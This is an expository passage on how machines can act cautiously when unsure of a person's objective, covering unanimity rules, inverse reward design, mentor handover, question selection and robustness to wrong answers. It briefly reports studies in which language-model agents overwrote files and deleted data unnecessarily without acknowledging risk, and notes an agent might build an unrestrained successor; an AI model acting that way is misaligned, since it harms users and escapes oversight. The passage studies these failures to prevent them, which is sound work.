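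With infinitely many hypotheses, coverage can be zero however many examples the program gets. El-Yaniv and Wiener place the items on two arcs that bulge towards each other, and each hypothesis is a straight line that divides the items into two classes. A new item always lies slightly past the line joining its two neighbours, so some line that fits all the examples puts it on the wrong side, and the program has to refuse it. A linear reward function also sorts comparisons by a flat boundary, so a robot with a polytope of possible reward functions can have zero coverage too. But the arcs are a worst case. If the items come from a few bell-shaped clusters, coverage approaches 100% as the examples accumulate.

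Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, tested unanimity on real questions about US geography, which a program had to translate into database queries. The training examples don't show which word produces which part of a query, so many mappings from words to parts fit them, but these mappings can still agree about a new question. After seeing translations of "cities in Ohio", "cities in Iowa" and "area of Iowa", the program can work out "area of Ohio" by subtracting the second from the first and adding the third. To check for agreement, it compares only two of the infinitely many consistent mappings, one from the interior of the consistent set and another chosen at random close by. If any two consistent mappings disagree about a question, these two will also disagree with probability 1.

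Khani and colleagues trained the program on 600 questions and tested it on 280. It produced the right query parts for 70% of the test questions and a complete query for 59%, with no errors. The best ordinary system of the time got 91% right but gave no guarantee for any particular answer. Because the test yielded only about 165 complete queries, the true error rate could still be nearly 2%. Khani and colleagues also acknowledge that real questions break their assumptions. They suggest that people handle the questions the program doesn't answer.

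### A designer's reward function as evidence

Unlike a program that can leave a question blank, a robot that is already moving has to do something. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) reports an early test of caution in this setting. The feedback was a reward function that a designer had written for a robot travelling to a target. The designer had dirt paths and grass in mind, but the robot encountered lava. If it followed the reward function literally, it might drive straight through the lava.

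In inverse reward design, the robot treats the written function, called a proxy, as evidence about the true one. A proxy is likely if the behaviour it produces on the designer's training map scores well under the true reward function:

P(proxy | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃)

Here w lists the weights of a candidate for the true reward function, φ̃ lists the average feature totals of the behaviour that the proxy produces on the training map, and β reflects the designer's skill. The training map has no lava, so the lava total is 0 and the weight on lava doesn't affect the probability, which leaves every lava weight as plausible as it was before the designer wrote the proxy. The robot samples candidates from the resulting distribution and plans for the worst of them.

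The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured how often the robot entered lava. When every terrain had its own feature, the cautious robot reliably avoided lava, unlike a robot that followed the proxy exactly as written. In another version, the readings from two sensors agreed everywhere on the training map, but on the test map lava gave the same reading as grass on one sensor and the same reading as the target on the other. The cautious robot went to the target that both sensors' readings indicated.

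Another test removed the lava feature and gave the robot 50 raw readings for each cell. Caution still worked well when the proxy reward was a weighted sum of these readings. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

The experiments used small simulated maps on which the robot could usually find a familiar kind of route, so caution did little harm to its performance. Elsewhere caution could do more harm, because the robot would also avoid a pot of gold if it had never seen one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be key to solving this problem.

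### Which default is safe?

The same experiments show that a robot can end up with a default nobody chose. A worst-case robot favours whatever baseline it measures against, and an action can become that baseline if the features happen to give it a score of 0 under every candidate. The robot then follows the unanimity rule with that action as its default.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points. If the starting state is worth 0 under every candidate reward function, a very uncertain robot stays where it is. If average behaviour on the training map is worth 0, the robot falls back on something like that behaviour. The third option scores each path relative to all the other paths the robot could take. Falling back on training behaviour worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. The researchers expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

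They also let the worst candidate change at every step. This can exaggerate the danger, as it did for the robot's two trips, but here it made the robot safer. In a limited sample, there may be no single candidate that has the worst weight for every terrain.

A default that is safe at the start of a task may become unsafe later. The delivery robot can wait safely at the depot but not in the middle of a road. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that AI agents should be able to abstain. It points out that an early irreversible action limits every later correction, and that an agent builds further steps on any assumption it fails to check. An agent therefore needs to hold back before the first step it can't undo.

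Holding back at that point may often do little to hinder the task. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined a sample of unsafe agent actions and found that almost all were unnecessary for the task and 75% were irreversible. Overwriting files and deleting data were the most common. However, the agents took 97% of these actions without acknowledging any risk, so a rule that relies on agents to mention their doubts would seldom have stopped them. Comparing candidates doesn't require an agent to mention doubts, but it helps only if at least one candidate counts the damage as bad.

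### When the machine must pick something

A system that samples several answers from a language model may have no default and have to return one of them. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) examines when a machine can learn to choose a good one.

In their set-up, the reward function gives 1 to a good answer and 0 to a bad one. A fixed language model, called the reference model, supplies k answers to each question, and each answer is good with probability at least γ. If γ is 25%, twelve answers include at least one good one about 97% of the time. The machine is trained on m questions, with every answer marked good or bad. It then has to select a good answer from k answers to a new question.

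The machine can use this fact to narrow the version space. From the reward functions that agree with all the training marks, it keeps those that accept at least one of the new answers. Hanneke and colleagues call the result the test-aware version space. Let R̂ be this set. Unanimity then means taking the pointwise minimum:

r_min(x, y) = min over r in R̂ of r(x, y)

This is 1 only if every reward function in R̂ accepts answer y to question x. Hanneke and colleagues call this approach pessimism and use three examples to compare it with fitting a single reward function. I retell the examples here in everyday terms.

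**Fitting the training marks can miss a safe answer.** Suppose each question has a plain answer, which is always good, and an elaborate one, which is good for some questions but not others, with no pattern. A reward function that fits the training marks may accept both answers to every new question. The machine must then break the tie, and may return a bad elaborate answer every time. A pessimistic machine avoids this even without training data. Every candidate reward function accepts the plain answer, so the machine returns it whenever it is available. If only the elaborate answer is available, it must be good, because at least one available answer always is.

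Suppose the possible answers run from mildest to strongest, and all answers up to some limit are good. The limit varies unpredictably between questions, and the reference model produces only the strongest good answer and the one just beyond it. A binary reward function learned before the new answers arrive must be set without knowing the limit. With 101 possible answers and limits spread evenly from 1 to 100, choosing by that function gives a good answer at most 50.5% of the time when both answers appear and ties are broken at random. Pessimism here means picking the mildest answer available, which must be good if any of them is. A numerical score that falls from mild to strong would also work here, but Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether learned scores of this kind can succeed more generally.

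Suppose the plain and elaborate answers from the earlier example swap roles for one unknown question. Any new question might be the exception, so some candidates accept only the plain answer and others accept only the elaborate one. Pessimism therefore gives both answers a score of 0. The machine could still sensibly give the plain answer to any question it hasn't seen before, because an exception common enough to cause many mistakes would probably have appeared in training.

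Hanneke and colleagues identify a number, the alignment dimension, that determines whether learning is possible. Given d pairs of answers, where both answers in a pair belong to the same question, there are 2ᵈ ways to pick a winner from each pair. The alignment dimension is the largest d for which some set of d pairs has, for every one of these ways, a reward function that accepts all the winners and rejects all the losers.

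The dimension is 0 when the plain answer is always good, because it is good under every candidate. It is also 0 for answers ordered by strength, because under any candidate where a stronger answer is good, the milder ones are good too. With the hidden exception it is 1, because the elaborate answer can be better than the plain one for one question but not for two. Hanneke and colleagues prove that a machine can learn to select good answers if and only if the dimension is finite. If it is infinite, then for any fixed amount of training there are cases in which the marks provide almost no information about new questions.

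When the dimension is finite, the machine can hold a tournament:

1. For each training question, draw two of the answers at random. Keep the pair if exactly one answer is good.
2. Use these pairs to learn a rule that predicts which of two answers is good.
3. For a new question, apply the rule to every pair of answers and return the answer with the most wins.

Suppose 3 of the 12 answers are good and the rule is always right when it compares a good answer with a bad one. Each good answer then wins at least 9 comparisons, and each bad answer wins at most 8, because it can only beat other bad answers. The answer with the most wins must therefore be good, no matter how the rule judges two good answers or two bad ones.

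If the machine may return a bad answer to a share ε of questions, the number of training questions that suffices grows roughly as k²(d + ln(1/δ))/ε, where d is now the alignment dimension. For k = 12 and ε = 5%, k²/ε is 2,880, which must still be multiplied by d + ln(1/δ) and an unspecified constant. The theorem also assumes that the true reward function is in the class and that the machine receives marks for all k answers to each training question. In practice, people usually compare only two answers. Hanneke and colleagues leave open how to learn from such comparisons and how to handle rewards with more than two levels.

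### Votes instead of vetoes

Under unanimity, any one candidate can veto an action. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives each candidate a weighted vote instead. In its setting, the machine answers a question and then sees one correct answer, but gets no feedback on whether its own answer was also correct.

Picking any candidate that fits what the person has shown can fail in this setting as well. Suppose one candidate accepts only the answer 0 and another accepts both 0 and 1. If the person always shows 0, both candidates will continue to fit, and a machine that picks the more permissive one may keep answering 1. A vote among the candidates would choose 0 because both accept it.

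Joshi and colleagues start with a weight of 1 for each candidate and repeat these steps:

1. Return the answer whose supporters have the greatest total weight.
2. When the person shows a correct answer, delete every candidate that rejects it.
3. Double the weight of each remaining candidate that rejected the machine's own answer.

For the delivery robot, an action counts as correct under a candidate if it is better than waiting. Fast is correct under r1 and r2, and Slow is correct under r1 and r3, so the vote is tied. If the robot breaks the tie by going Fast and the owner then demonstrates Slow, the robot deletes r2 and doubles r3's weight, so Slow now leads 3 to 1.

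The total weight never rises, because the deleted candidates weigh at least as much as those that double. Each mistake doubles the weight of the true candidate, which can't exceed the total. With N candidates, the machine therefore makes at most log₂ N mistakes, or 19 for a million candidates. A machine that requests an answer whenever its candidates disagree makes no mistakes, but each answer may remove only one candidate, so it might need 999,999 answers. Voting is clearly better if mistakes do little harm, but limiting their number helps little if the first one destroys something irreplaceable.

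For imperfect demonstrations, Joshi and colleagues also give a version that changes the weights more gently. Their guarantees cover only finite lists of candidates, and the running time of a straightforward implementation grows in proportion to the length of the list. The tournament of Hanneke and colleagues also works for infinite classes, but it requires knowing which training answers are bad, whereas the method of Joshi and colleagues requires only one correct answer per question.

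### When waiting does harm

The unanimity rule can keep the robot at the default however bad the default might be. Suppose the parcel is urgent medicine under r1, so waiting is worth −20 there and still 0 under r2 and r3. Fast still fails the unanimity test under r3 and Slow still fails it under r2, so the robot waits, although waiting could now be 30 worse than going Fast. Under minimax regret, the robot would choose Slow, whose largest regret is still 7. If waiting were worth −20 under all three candidates, both trips would pass the unanimity test, and the robot would need another rule to choose between them.

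Checking can do harm too. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) describes a language-model critic that interrupts agents when it predicts a failure. One agent, asked to name the *Roseanne* star who appears in *Scream 2*, had the right answer immediately. The critic's interruption led it to search, the search led to another interruption, and the agent used up its 18 steps without answering. In other cases, interruptions prompted research that corrected a wrong first guess. A robot that keeps checking with its owner could run out of time in the same way, so the value of Wait should account for the downside of delay.

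### Handing control to a mentor

Instead of waiting, a machine can hand control to a mentor, meaning a trusted person or program that has a safe way to continue. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, prove guarantees for an agent that does this. Unlike an overseer who blocks bad actions, the mentor doesn't have to recognise every dangerous action.

The agent keeps a weighted mixture of models of its environment. The true rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but some of the models allow a reward of −L, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying something new and a great deal to lose. If it gives probability p to receiving −L from now on, its predicted value, averaged over future steps, is at most

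(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−L) = 1 − (L + 1)p

The agent hands over control whenever its predicted value is −1 or lower. This is guaranteed once p reaches 2/(L + 1), a probability of 0.2% when L = 999. With a large L, even a model with little weight can therefore block an action, much as a single candidate can under unanimity.

The agent also hands control to a mentor at random times, so that it can learn from strategies it would not have tried. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost every step. The share of time mentors are in control shrinks towards zero, but slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99, the schedule in their theorem leaves a mentor in control about 70% of the time around step one million, and about a quarter of the time around step one billion.

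The safety guarantee covers any event that a short program can detect. If L is large enough, the agent acting on its own will never cause such an event unless a mentor has caused it first. The required L doubles with every extra bit in the program, so a 100-bit program needs an L of at least 10³⁰, up to a constant factor. The upper bound on the number of safety handovers grows in proportion to L, so at that size it no longer shows that handovers will be rare in practice.

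The proofs assume that the true environment is in the mixture and that the mentors never cause the harmful event themselves, even when they take over from another policy partway through a task. The safety guarantee requires the mixture to include every computable environment, so no computer can run the agent exactly, though Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that neural networks might approximate it. The agent can't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it may also avoid achievements beyond its mentors' abilities. It might also build a successor without the same restraint, and a mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

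## Which question should the machine ask next?

A machine that holds back because its candidate objectives disagree can ask the person to settle the disagreement. Answering takes the person's time, so the machine should ask the questions that help most.

A yes-or-no question helps only if the candidates disagree about the answer. The answer then rules out one group, but that may be the smaller one, so no question is certain to remove more than half the candidates. Singling out one of N candidates therefore takes at least log₂ N answers in the worst case, however well the machine chooses its questions. That means two answers for three candidates and twenty for a million. *Neural Program Synthesis with Query* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the process as a tree with a question at each node, an answer on each branch and a program at each leaf. With four branches at each node,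 the tree needs only ten levels to reach a million leaves.

To get close to this limit, the machine needs questions that divide the candidates evenly. Suppose the owner minds the robot crossing exactly one of 100 flower beds. Asking about one bed at a time may take 99 questions, but halving the candidates with each question, starting with whether the bed is among the first 50, takes at most seven.

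### Four ways to score a question

The simplest score measures how evenly a question splits the candidates. If H is the version space and Hᵢ contains the candidates that survive answer i, the score is

1 − max over i of |Hᵢ| / |H|

*Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "disambiguation power" for the share of candidates that the machine is sure to remove after asking a question, whatever the person answers.

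When the candidates are weights that can take any value, volume replaces counting. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, choose the comparison that removes the most volume. In a simulated driving task, their method found the right reward faster than methods that did not choose or construct their questions. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, write the rule as

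max over A and B of min { E[1 − P(A ≻ B | w)], E[1 − P(B ≻ A | w)] }

where E averages over the current distribution of weights w. If the person never errs, each probability is 0 or 1, and the formula gives the volume removed by the less helpful answer.

If the person does err, this score can favor a useless question. Suppose A and B are the same trip. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives each answer a probability of ½ under every candidate, so the question gets the highest possible score, ½, even though the machine learns nothing from the answer. Palan and colleagues use an approximation from Sadigh and colleagues, min(1, exp(w·(φ(A) − φ(B)))), which gives identical trips a score of 0. They still warn that a search for the best question can settle on two trips that are both uninformative.

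Expected information gain deals with the flaw directly:

I(w; answer) = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

Here H is entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable an answer is. It is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for an answer that is certain. The first term is large when the machine can't predict the answer, and the second is large when the person would be unsure how to answer even though they know what they want. For two identical trips both terms are 1, so the gain is 0.

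Huang and colleagues trained a neural network to choose questions by this measure. The questions were inputs for an unknown program in Karel, a simple language for moving a robot around a grid, and the answers were the program's outputs. From five of these input-output pairs, a second network recovered the exact program 41% of the time. The rate was 29% with random pairs and also 41% with pairs designed by someone who knew the program.

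The fourth score measures how much better the machine will be able to act. If ℛ is the current set of reward functions and MMR is its minimax regret, the score is

MMR(ℛ) − average over answers of MMR(ℛ after the answer)

In *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) compute this with a plain average over "yes" and "no".

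The delivery robot, with r1, r2 and r3 still in its version space, shows how far the scores can diverge.

| | "Fast or Slow?" | "Slow or Wait?" |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates left | r1 and r2, or r3 | r1 and r3, or r2 |
| Share sure to go | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Information gain, no errors | 0.92 bits | 0.92 bits |
| Information gain, β = 1 | 0.91 bits | 0.45 bits |
| Minimax regret left | 0 or 0 | 6 or 0 |
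| Average regret reduction | 7 | 4 |

The first question is more useful, although both split the candidates two to one. If the owner answers "Fast", r1 and r2 remain, and the robot can go Fast, which is best under both. If the owner answers "Slow", only r3 remains, and the robot can go Slow. Either answer settles the action, even if it doesn't identify the objective. The second question may leave r1 and r3, which have different best trips. The robot's best choice is then to go Slow and risk a regret of 6.

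Information gain also favours the first question once the owner can err, but its score reflects how hard the question is to answer, while the regret score reflects what the robot would do with the answer. As before, an owner whose objective is r2 would get "Slow or Wait?" wrong about 27% of the time.

Counting inherits the problem with duplicate candidates, and regret the problem with rescaled ones.

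### Asking about the rewards that matter

Scoring every possible question by regret is slow, because the machine has to solve a new minimax problem for each answer to each question. Regan and Boutilier tested a shortcut. Their machine asks bound questions, such as "Is the reward for this action in this state at least b?", and sets b at the middle of the range that is still possible. Either answer halves the range. What remains is to choose which reward to ask about, and they compared two rules:

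- **Halve the largest gap.** Ask about the reward with the widest range, Δ(s, a).
- **Current solution.** Ask about the reward with the largest value of f(s, a)Δ(s, a) or g(s, a)Δ(s, a).

In the second rule, f is the visitation frequency under the machine's current minimax-regret policy, and g is the frequency under the rival policy that makes its regret largest. Suppose one reward has a range 10 wide and a frequency of 0.1 under both policies, while another has a range 3 wide and a frequency of 1. The first rule picks the reward with the wider range, but the second rule picks the other because 3 × 1 is greater than 10 × 0.1. If neither policy ever takes an action, that action's reward can't affect the difference in their values.

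The experiments compared both rules on 20 random problems, each with 10 states, 5 actions and so 50 unknown rewards, using a simulated user who answered truthfully. The current-solution rule brought minimax regret to zero in fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per reward. Halving the largest gap reduced regret more slowly but narrowed the possible ranges of the rewards much further, to 15.6% of their original total width, compared with 67.8% for the current-solution rule. With that rule, the machine asked no questions about most rewards and up to eight about a few.

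A larger test, with 900 unknown rewards, involved sharing computing resources between two servers. After 200 questions, regret was almost zero and the machine had asked about only 12% of the rewards. When it used a maximin policy to weight the gaps instead, it asked about 68% of the rewards and regret fell more slowly. On the random problems, regret-based questions even led to better worst-case values than maximin-based ones, except at the very start.

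Halving the largest gap has a guarantee that the other rule lacks. Boutilier and colleagues studied single choices, such as which car to rent, and proved that n log₂(m/ε) questions are enough to bring minimax regret down to ε, where n is the number of unknown values and m is an initial limit on regret, found by adding up the widest gaps. With 150 unknown values, reducing that limit a hundredfold could take about 1,000 questions.

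In practice, the current-solution rule needed far fewer questions. In a simulation with 150 unknown values and nearly 62 billion possible configurations of a rental car, it reduced regret from 18% of the best value to under 2% in 80 questions, and to almost zero within 160. Halving the largest gap did poorly because it asked about combinations of features that no available car had. On problems small enough to score every question by regret reduction, the current-solution rule did nearly as well as the full calculation. Computing each question for the rental car took 83 seconds on average, but stopping the calculation after five seconds produced questions that were almost as useful.

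Boutilier and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, a version for comparisons in which the machine asks the person to compare its current choice with the rival that makes its regret largest. The delivery robot's current choice under minimax regret is Slow, and its largest regret, 7, occurs under r2, where the best action is Fast. So the robot asks "Fast or Slow?", and the answer settles which to choose. Under this rule, the machine also never asks a question whose answer it already knows, because as long as regret is above zero, each option scores higher under at least one candidate.

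The same idea works with a probability distribution in place of a set. In *Algorithmic Foundations for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lindner (2023) presents a method that chooses questions that help find a good policy, rather than ones that reduce the reward model's error everywhere. The method clearly outperformed earlier ones in simulations that included driving and robot control.

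### Multiple-choice questions about programs

Candidate programs have no list of weights to ask about, so many systems show the user an input and ask for the right output. But a person can easily make a mistake when the input is a large table or a crowded photograph. Barnaby and colleagues built a tool called Socrates that instead asks multiple-choice questions about what the program should do.

In their example, Alice wants to blur every face in her photos except her own, and she edits one photo to show this. Her edit also fits a program that blurs everyone who isn't smiling, one that blurs everyone who isn't blonde, and one that blurs everyone except the person furthest to the left. Socrates proceeds as follows:

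1. For each pair of programs, it finds conditions under which their outputs are certain to differ.
2. It combines some of these conditions into one imaginary scene. A solver picks the combination that separates the most pairs, minus a penalty for each condition, so that the scene stays simple.
3. It works out what every program would do in the scene and groups the programs that do the same thing.
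4. It merges the groups into at most four bins of roughly equal size. Each bin becomes an answer.
5. For each bin, it finds the shortest description that is true of every program in the bin and of none outside it.
6. A language model, GPT-4o, puts the question into everyday words.

The machine asks Alice which of three people should stay unblurred. Alice is blonde and smiling and isn't on the far left. Person X is smiling, isn't blonde and is on the far left. Person Y is blonde, isn't smiling and isn't on the far left. The answer "only Alice" keeps the program she wants, "Alice and X" keeps the one about smiling, "Alice and Y" keeps the one about blonde hair, and "none of the above" keeps the one about position.

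The ideal question would maximize disambiguation power minus a penalty for complexity. Searching for the scene and the answers together would take too long, so Socrates fixes the scene first, even though another scene might have allowed a better set of answers. It uses only a random sample of the programs in each round. To form the bins, it first estimates how hard each group would be to describe, and it searches further only if the descriptions are too complicated. For programs with loops, it checks only a fixed number of repetitions, and nothing verifies the language model's wording.

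Barnaby and colleagues tested Socrates on 157 tasks that involved tables, structured data files and photographs. The initial sets averaged 390 programs and always included the right one, and a simulated user answered every question correctly. Socrates found the right program every time, after an average of about four to six questions. Three earlier methods that ask for outputs found it in 76% to 86% of tasks. They mostly failed because they stopped once the remaining programs agreed on a fixed list of inputs, even though those programs could still differ on others. Socrates needed twice as many questions when it used any scene that separated two programs instead of choosing one carefully, and 84% more when it put programs into bins at random.

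Eighteen computer science students then answered questions of both kinds. They got 88.5% of the multiple-choice questions right, compared with 64.1% of the questions that asked for an output, and spent about the same time on each kind. The gap was widest for photographs, where students overlooked or misidentified objects.

That is a large improvement, but 88.5% is still low for a method that deletes every program inconsistent with an answer. If mistakes are independent, four answers in a row are all correct only 61% of the time, compared with 17% for the older kind of question. The perfect score on the 157 tasks therefore depends on a simulated user who always answers correctly. The students also had a written description of what the program should do, whereas real users may still be working out what they want.

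### Choosing the kind of feedback

People differ in how well they can give each kind of feedback. Palan and colleagues describe comparisons as more accurate than demonstrations but less informative. Steering a robot arm with many joints is difficult, and people may not want a machine to behave as they do. Some people, for example, want a self-driving car to drive less aggressively than they do. A comparison avoids these problems but yields only one yes-or-no answer.

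Their system, DemPref, therefore starts with demonstrations, which quickly identify a rough region of plausible weights, and then narrows that region with comparisons. It also asks the person to rank their own demonstration alongside the two trips it has generated, so that at least one option is likely to be reasonable. If the person ranks a new trip first, that trip replaces the demonstration in the next question. In simulations, DemPref needed fewer questions than a standard method that used comparisons alone. In a study with 15 people and a real robot arm, participants rated the robot's behavior as closer to what they wanted when it had learned through DemPref than when it had learned from demonstrations only.

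A machine could also choose which kind of feedback to request as it learns. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes a robot that can ask a person for feedback in formats such as approving an action, correcting it, picking the safer of two actions or demonstrating one. The robot groups similar situations and asks more about the groups where recent feedback differed from its predictions. It then picks a format based on how much information it expects to gain, how much effort the person would need to make and how likely they are to reply, with a bonus for formats it has rarely received.

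In four simulated tasks, such as reaching a goal without breaking vases, this approach did as well as or better than simpler rules like always choosing the format that takes the least human effort. Corrections were the most effective format on their own, but someone has to watch the robot constantly to give them. When the robot combined demonstrated actions with corrections, starting with demonstrations worked better in a box-pushing task, while starting with corrections worked better in the vase task. This is a good reason to let the machine adapt. However, the robot needs to know beforehand how much effort each format takes and how often people will reply, and the simulated people always gave accurate feedback.

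### Asking about behaviour that never happened

So far the robot has asked about trips it has made or could easily make, but the most useful question may be about something it should never try. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents ReQueST, a method that generates such behaviour and shows it to the person.

The method first learns a model of how the environment works from recorded behaviour. It then constructs an imaginary trajectory τ that maximises

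J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J measures how useful the trajectory would be as a question, p(τ) is its probability under the learned model, and λ sets how realistic it has to be. The person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and several neural networks learn from the labels. ReQueST uses four versions of J, each of which produces a different kind of trajectory:

- one on which the networks disagree most
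- one they rate very highly, in case they are rewarding something bad
- one they rate very badly, to collect examples of danger
- one unlike anything the person has labelled

In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal in the lower left of a map and avoid a trap in the upper right. During training it always started in the lower left, so it had little reason to go near the trap. In the test it started in the upper right. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position without entering one while it was learning the reward, and its agent never fell into the trap. Methods that used feedback only on behaviour the agent had tried identified no unsafe positions, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

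Reddy and colleagues designed that test to favour imaginary questions, so it shows that the method can work but not how often it will help. The best amount of realism varied by task. The map task needed λ = 0, which let the method place the agent anywhere, while the method did best in a car-racing game when every imagined trajectory was possible under the learned model. All the users were simulated, and real people might struggle to judge a strange imaginary scene.

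In these experiments, the machine learned its model mostly from random behaviour, which can itself be dangerous. Reddy and colleagues point out that many later tasks could share one model, and that safe demonstrations or records of past accidents could supply the data. The delivery robot could ask about driving through flowers without doing it, but it would need to know roughly what would happen if it did.

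### When to stop

A machine that acts on minimax regret can naturally stop asking questions once regret falls to an acceptable level. Boutilier and colleagues recompute the regret after each answer and compare it with a threshold. If the threshold is zero, the delivery robot stops after "Fast or Slow?", even if r1 and r2 both remain possible.

Insisting on zero can require extra questions. On Regan and Boutilier's random problems, the machine had a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions but needed more to prove that it was nearly optimal. Those extra questions are worth asking if a mistake would be serious. Otherwise, the machine can stop when further improvement would be worth less than the person's time.

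*Asking Easy Questions* turns this trade-off into a rule for information gain. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) gives each question Q a cost c(Q) and has the robot ask the question with the highest value of

I(w; answer) − c(Q)

It proves that the robot should stop asking questions if and only if this highest value is negative. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) repeats the result and adds that it holds only for information gain and would be hard to adapt to volume removal.

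The rule is easy to apply, but it treats all information about the objective as valuable. Suppose the owner has answered "Fast" and a question must provide more than 0.3 bits to justify the owner's time. With β = 1, "Slow or Wait?" would still provide about 0.47 bits, because it helps to distinguish r1 from r2. The robot would ask the question, although it would go Fast whichever is right. Somebody also has to decide how many bits a minute of the owner's time is worth. Regret is easier to compare with the owner's time, at least if the rewards have a familiar unit such as money.

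A machine that uses regret to choose its questions can stop asking too early if it looks only one question ahead. Suppose the robot can use the left or the right gate. A dog is behind one of them, and the owner wants the robot either to avoid the dog or to check on it. The correct gate is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. If the robot learns only where the dog is, or only what the owner wants, either gate could still be correct. Neither answer alone reduces regret, but together they reduce it from 1 to 0. A robot that stops when no single question would reduce regret would therefore ask neither. A robot that chose questions by information gain would keep asking, because each answer rules out two of the four possibilities. Looking several questions ahead would also solve the problem, but Boutilier and colleagues found this infeasible for all but the smallest cases.

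With ReQueST, the person decides when to stop. The imagined trajectories show them what the machine currently rates best and worst, and they can carry on until both look right. They can also check whether the cases the machine is uncertain about are easy for a person to judge. If so, the machine still has something to learn. Stopping this way requires no calculation of regret, but depends on the person noticing what is wrong.

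## What if an answer is wrong or the true objective was never a candidate?

The exact method assumes that every answer is correct and that the true objective is among the candidates (realizability). If either assumption fails, the robot can become certain that a bad action is right and stop asking questions.

### How one slip misleads the robot

Suppose the delivery robot's owner wants quiet, so r4 is the true objective. When the owner compared the two past trips, they clicked on the wrong one, which removed r4. The robot now asks "Fast or Slow?" and the owner truthfully says Fast, because the slow trip makes noise for longer. This answer removes r3. Fast is the best action under both r1 and r2, so the robot finds no remaining regret and goes Fast. The trip is worth −10 to the owner, while waiting would have been worth 0.

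The second answer was correct, but it removed the only remaining candidate that scored Fast below Wait. The unanimity rule wouldn't have helped, since r1 and r2 both score Fast above Wait. Choosing questions more carefully wouldn't have helped either. Asking "Fast or Wait?" would reveal the mistake, but r1 and r2 predict the same answer, so any method that assumes its version space contains the true objective would rate the question as uninformative.

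The more answers a machine needs, the more likely it is that one of them is wrong. Singling out one of a million candidates takes 20 answers. If each has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the true objective remains a candidate after all 20 only 12% of the time. With a 1% chance of error, that rises to 82%. Asking every question five times and taking the majority answer would raise the 12% to 84%, but could take 100 answers. Repetition also helps only with careless slips, because an owner who misunderstood a clip would probably give the same wrong answer each time.

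### Lowering weights instead of deleting

Suppose the robot instead keeps a probability distribution over all four candidates, starting with equal weights, and assumes that 10% of answers are wrong. After each answer, it multiplies each candidate's weight by 0.9 if the candidate agrees with the answer and by 0.1 if it doesn't.

| Candidate | Answer about past trips | Answer "Fast" | Product | Final weight |
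|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| r2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| r3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| r4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

The true objective is still a candidate, but it doesn't change the choice under expected value. Fast averages 4.5 + 2.7 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 6.4, compared with 0.95 for Slow and 0 for Wait, so the robot still chooses Fast. Maximin over all four candidates picks Wait, because Fast could be worth −10 and Slow −12. Keeping a candidate therefore protects the owner only if the decision rule gives it enough weight. CVaR lets the designer adjust that weight by changing the size of the tail. Here it picks Wait if the tail is smaller than about 23% and Fast if it is larger.

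Maximin has the opposite fault because it ignores the weights, so r4 would keep the robot at home even if a hundred more answers contradicted it. A designer could drop any candidate whose weight falls below some threshold, but this still deletes candidates, only after several disagreements instead of one. Cuts that tolerate a fixed share of wrong answers are a similar compromise.

Keeping r4 also lets the robot recover from the slip after two more answers. Asking "Fast or Wait?" now provides about 0.21 bits of information, because r3 and r4 disagree with r1 and r2 about it. If the owner truthfully says Wait, all four weights become equal, and Fast and Wait tie at an expected value of 0. A second "Wait" raises the combined weight of r3 and r4 to 90% and lowers the expected value of Fast to −6.4, so the robot stays at home.

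Preference robust optimisation plans for the worst preferences that fit a person's choices. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) notes that the extensive work on this method assumes no response errors, and calls allowing for such errors a promising direction.

### An empty version space

Under the exact method, the owner's first "Wait" would have contradicted both r1 and r2 and left no candidates. This can happen only if an answer was wrong or the true objective was never in the hypothesis class, so it is a useful warning. Asking the same questions again may show which, because the owner will probably correct a slip but will repeat the contradictory answers if their objective is missing from the class.

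But the robot may never get this warning. The owner who minds the flower bed and is also expecting hot food values Fast at −6, Slow at −1 and Wait at 0, and none of the robot's candidates has these values. Asked "Fast or Slow?", the owner truthfully says Slow, which leaves only r3. The robot finds no remaining regret, stops asking and makes the slow trip, although the owner would rather it had waited. The answer to "Slow or Wait?" would have emptied the version space, but the robot had no reason to ask that question.

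Larger classes of candidates make the warning rarer. Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible patterns of answers, and a candidate without ties fits only one of them. The robot's four candidates can therefore fit at most four patterns, and any other pattern would empty the set. A class of a million candidates could fit every possible pattern of 19 answers, even if no candidate resembles the owner's true objective.

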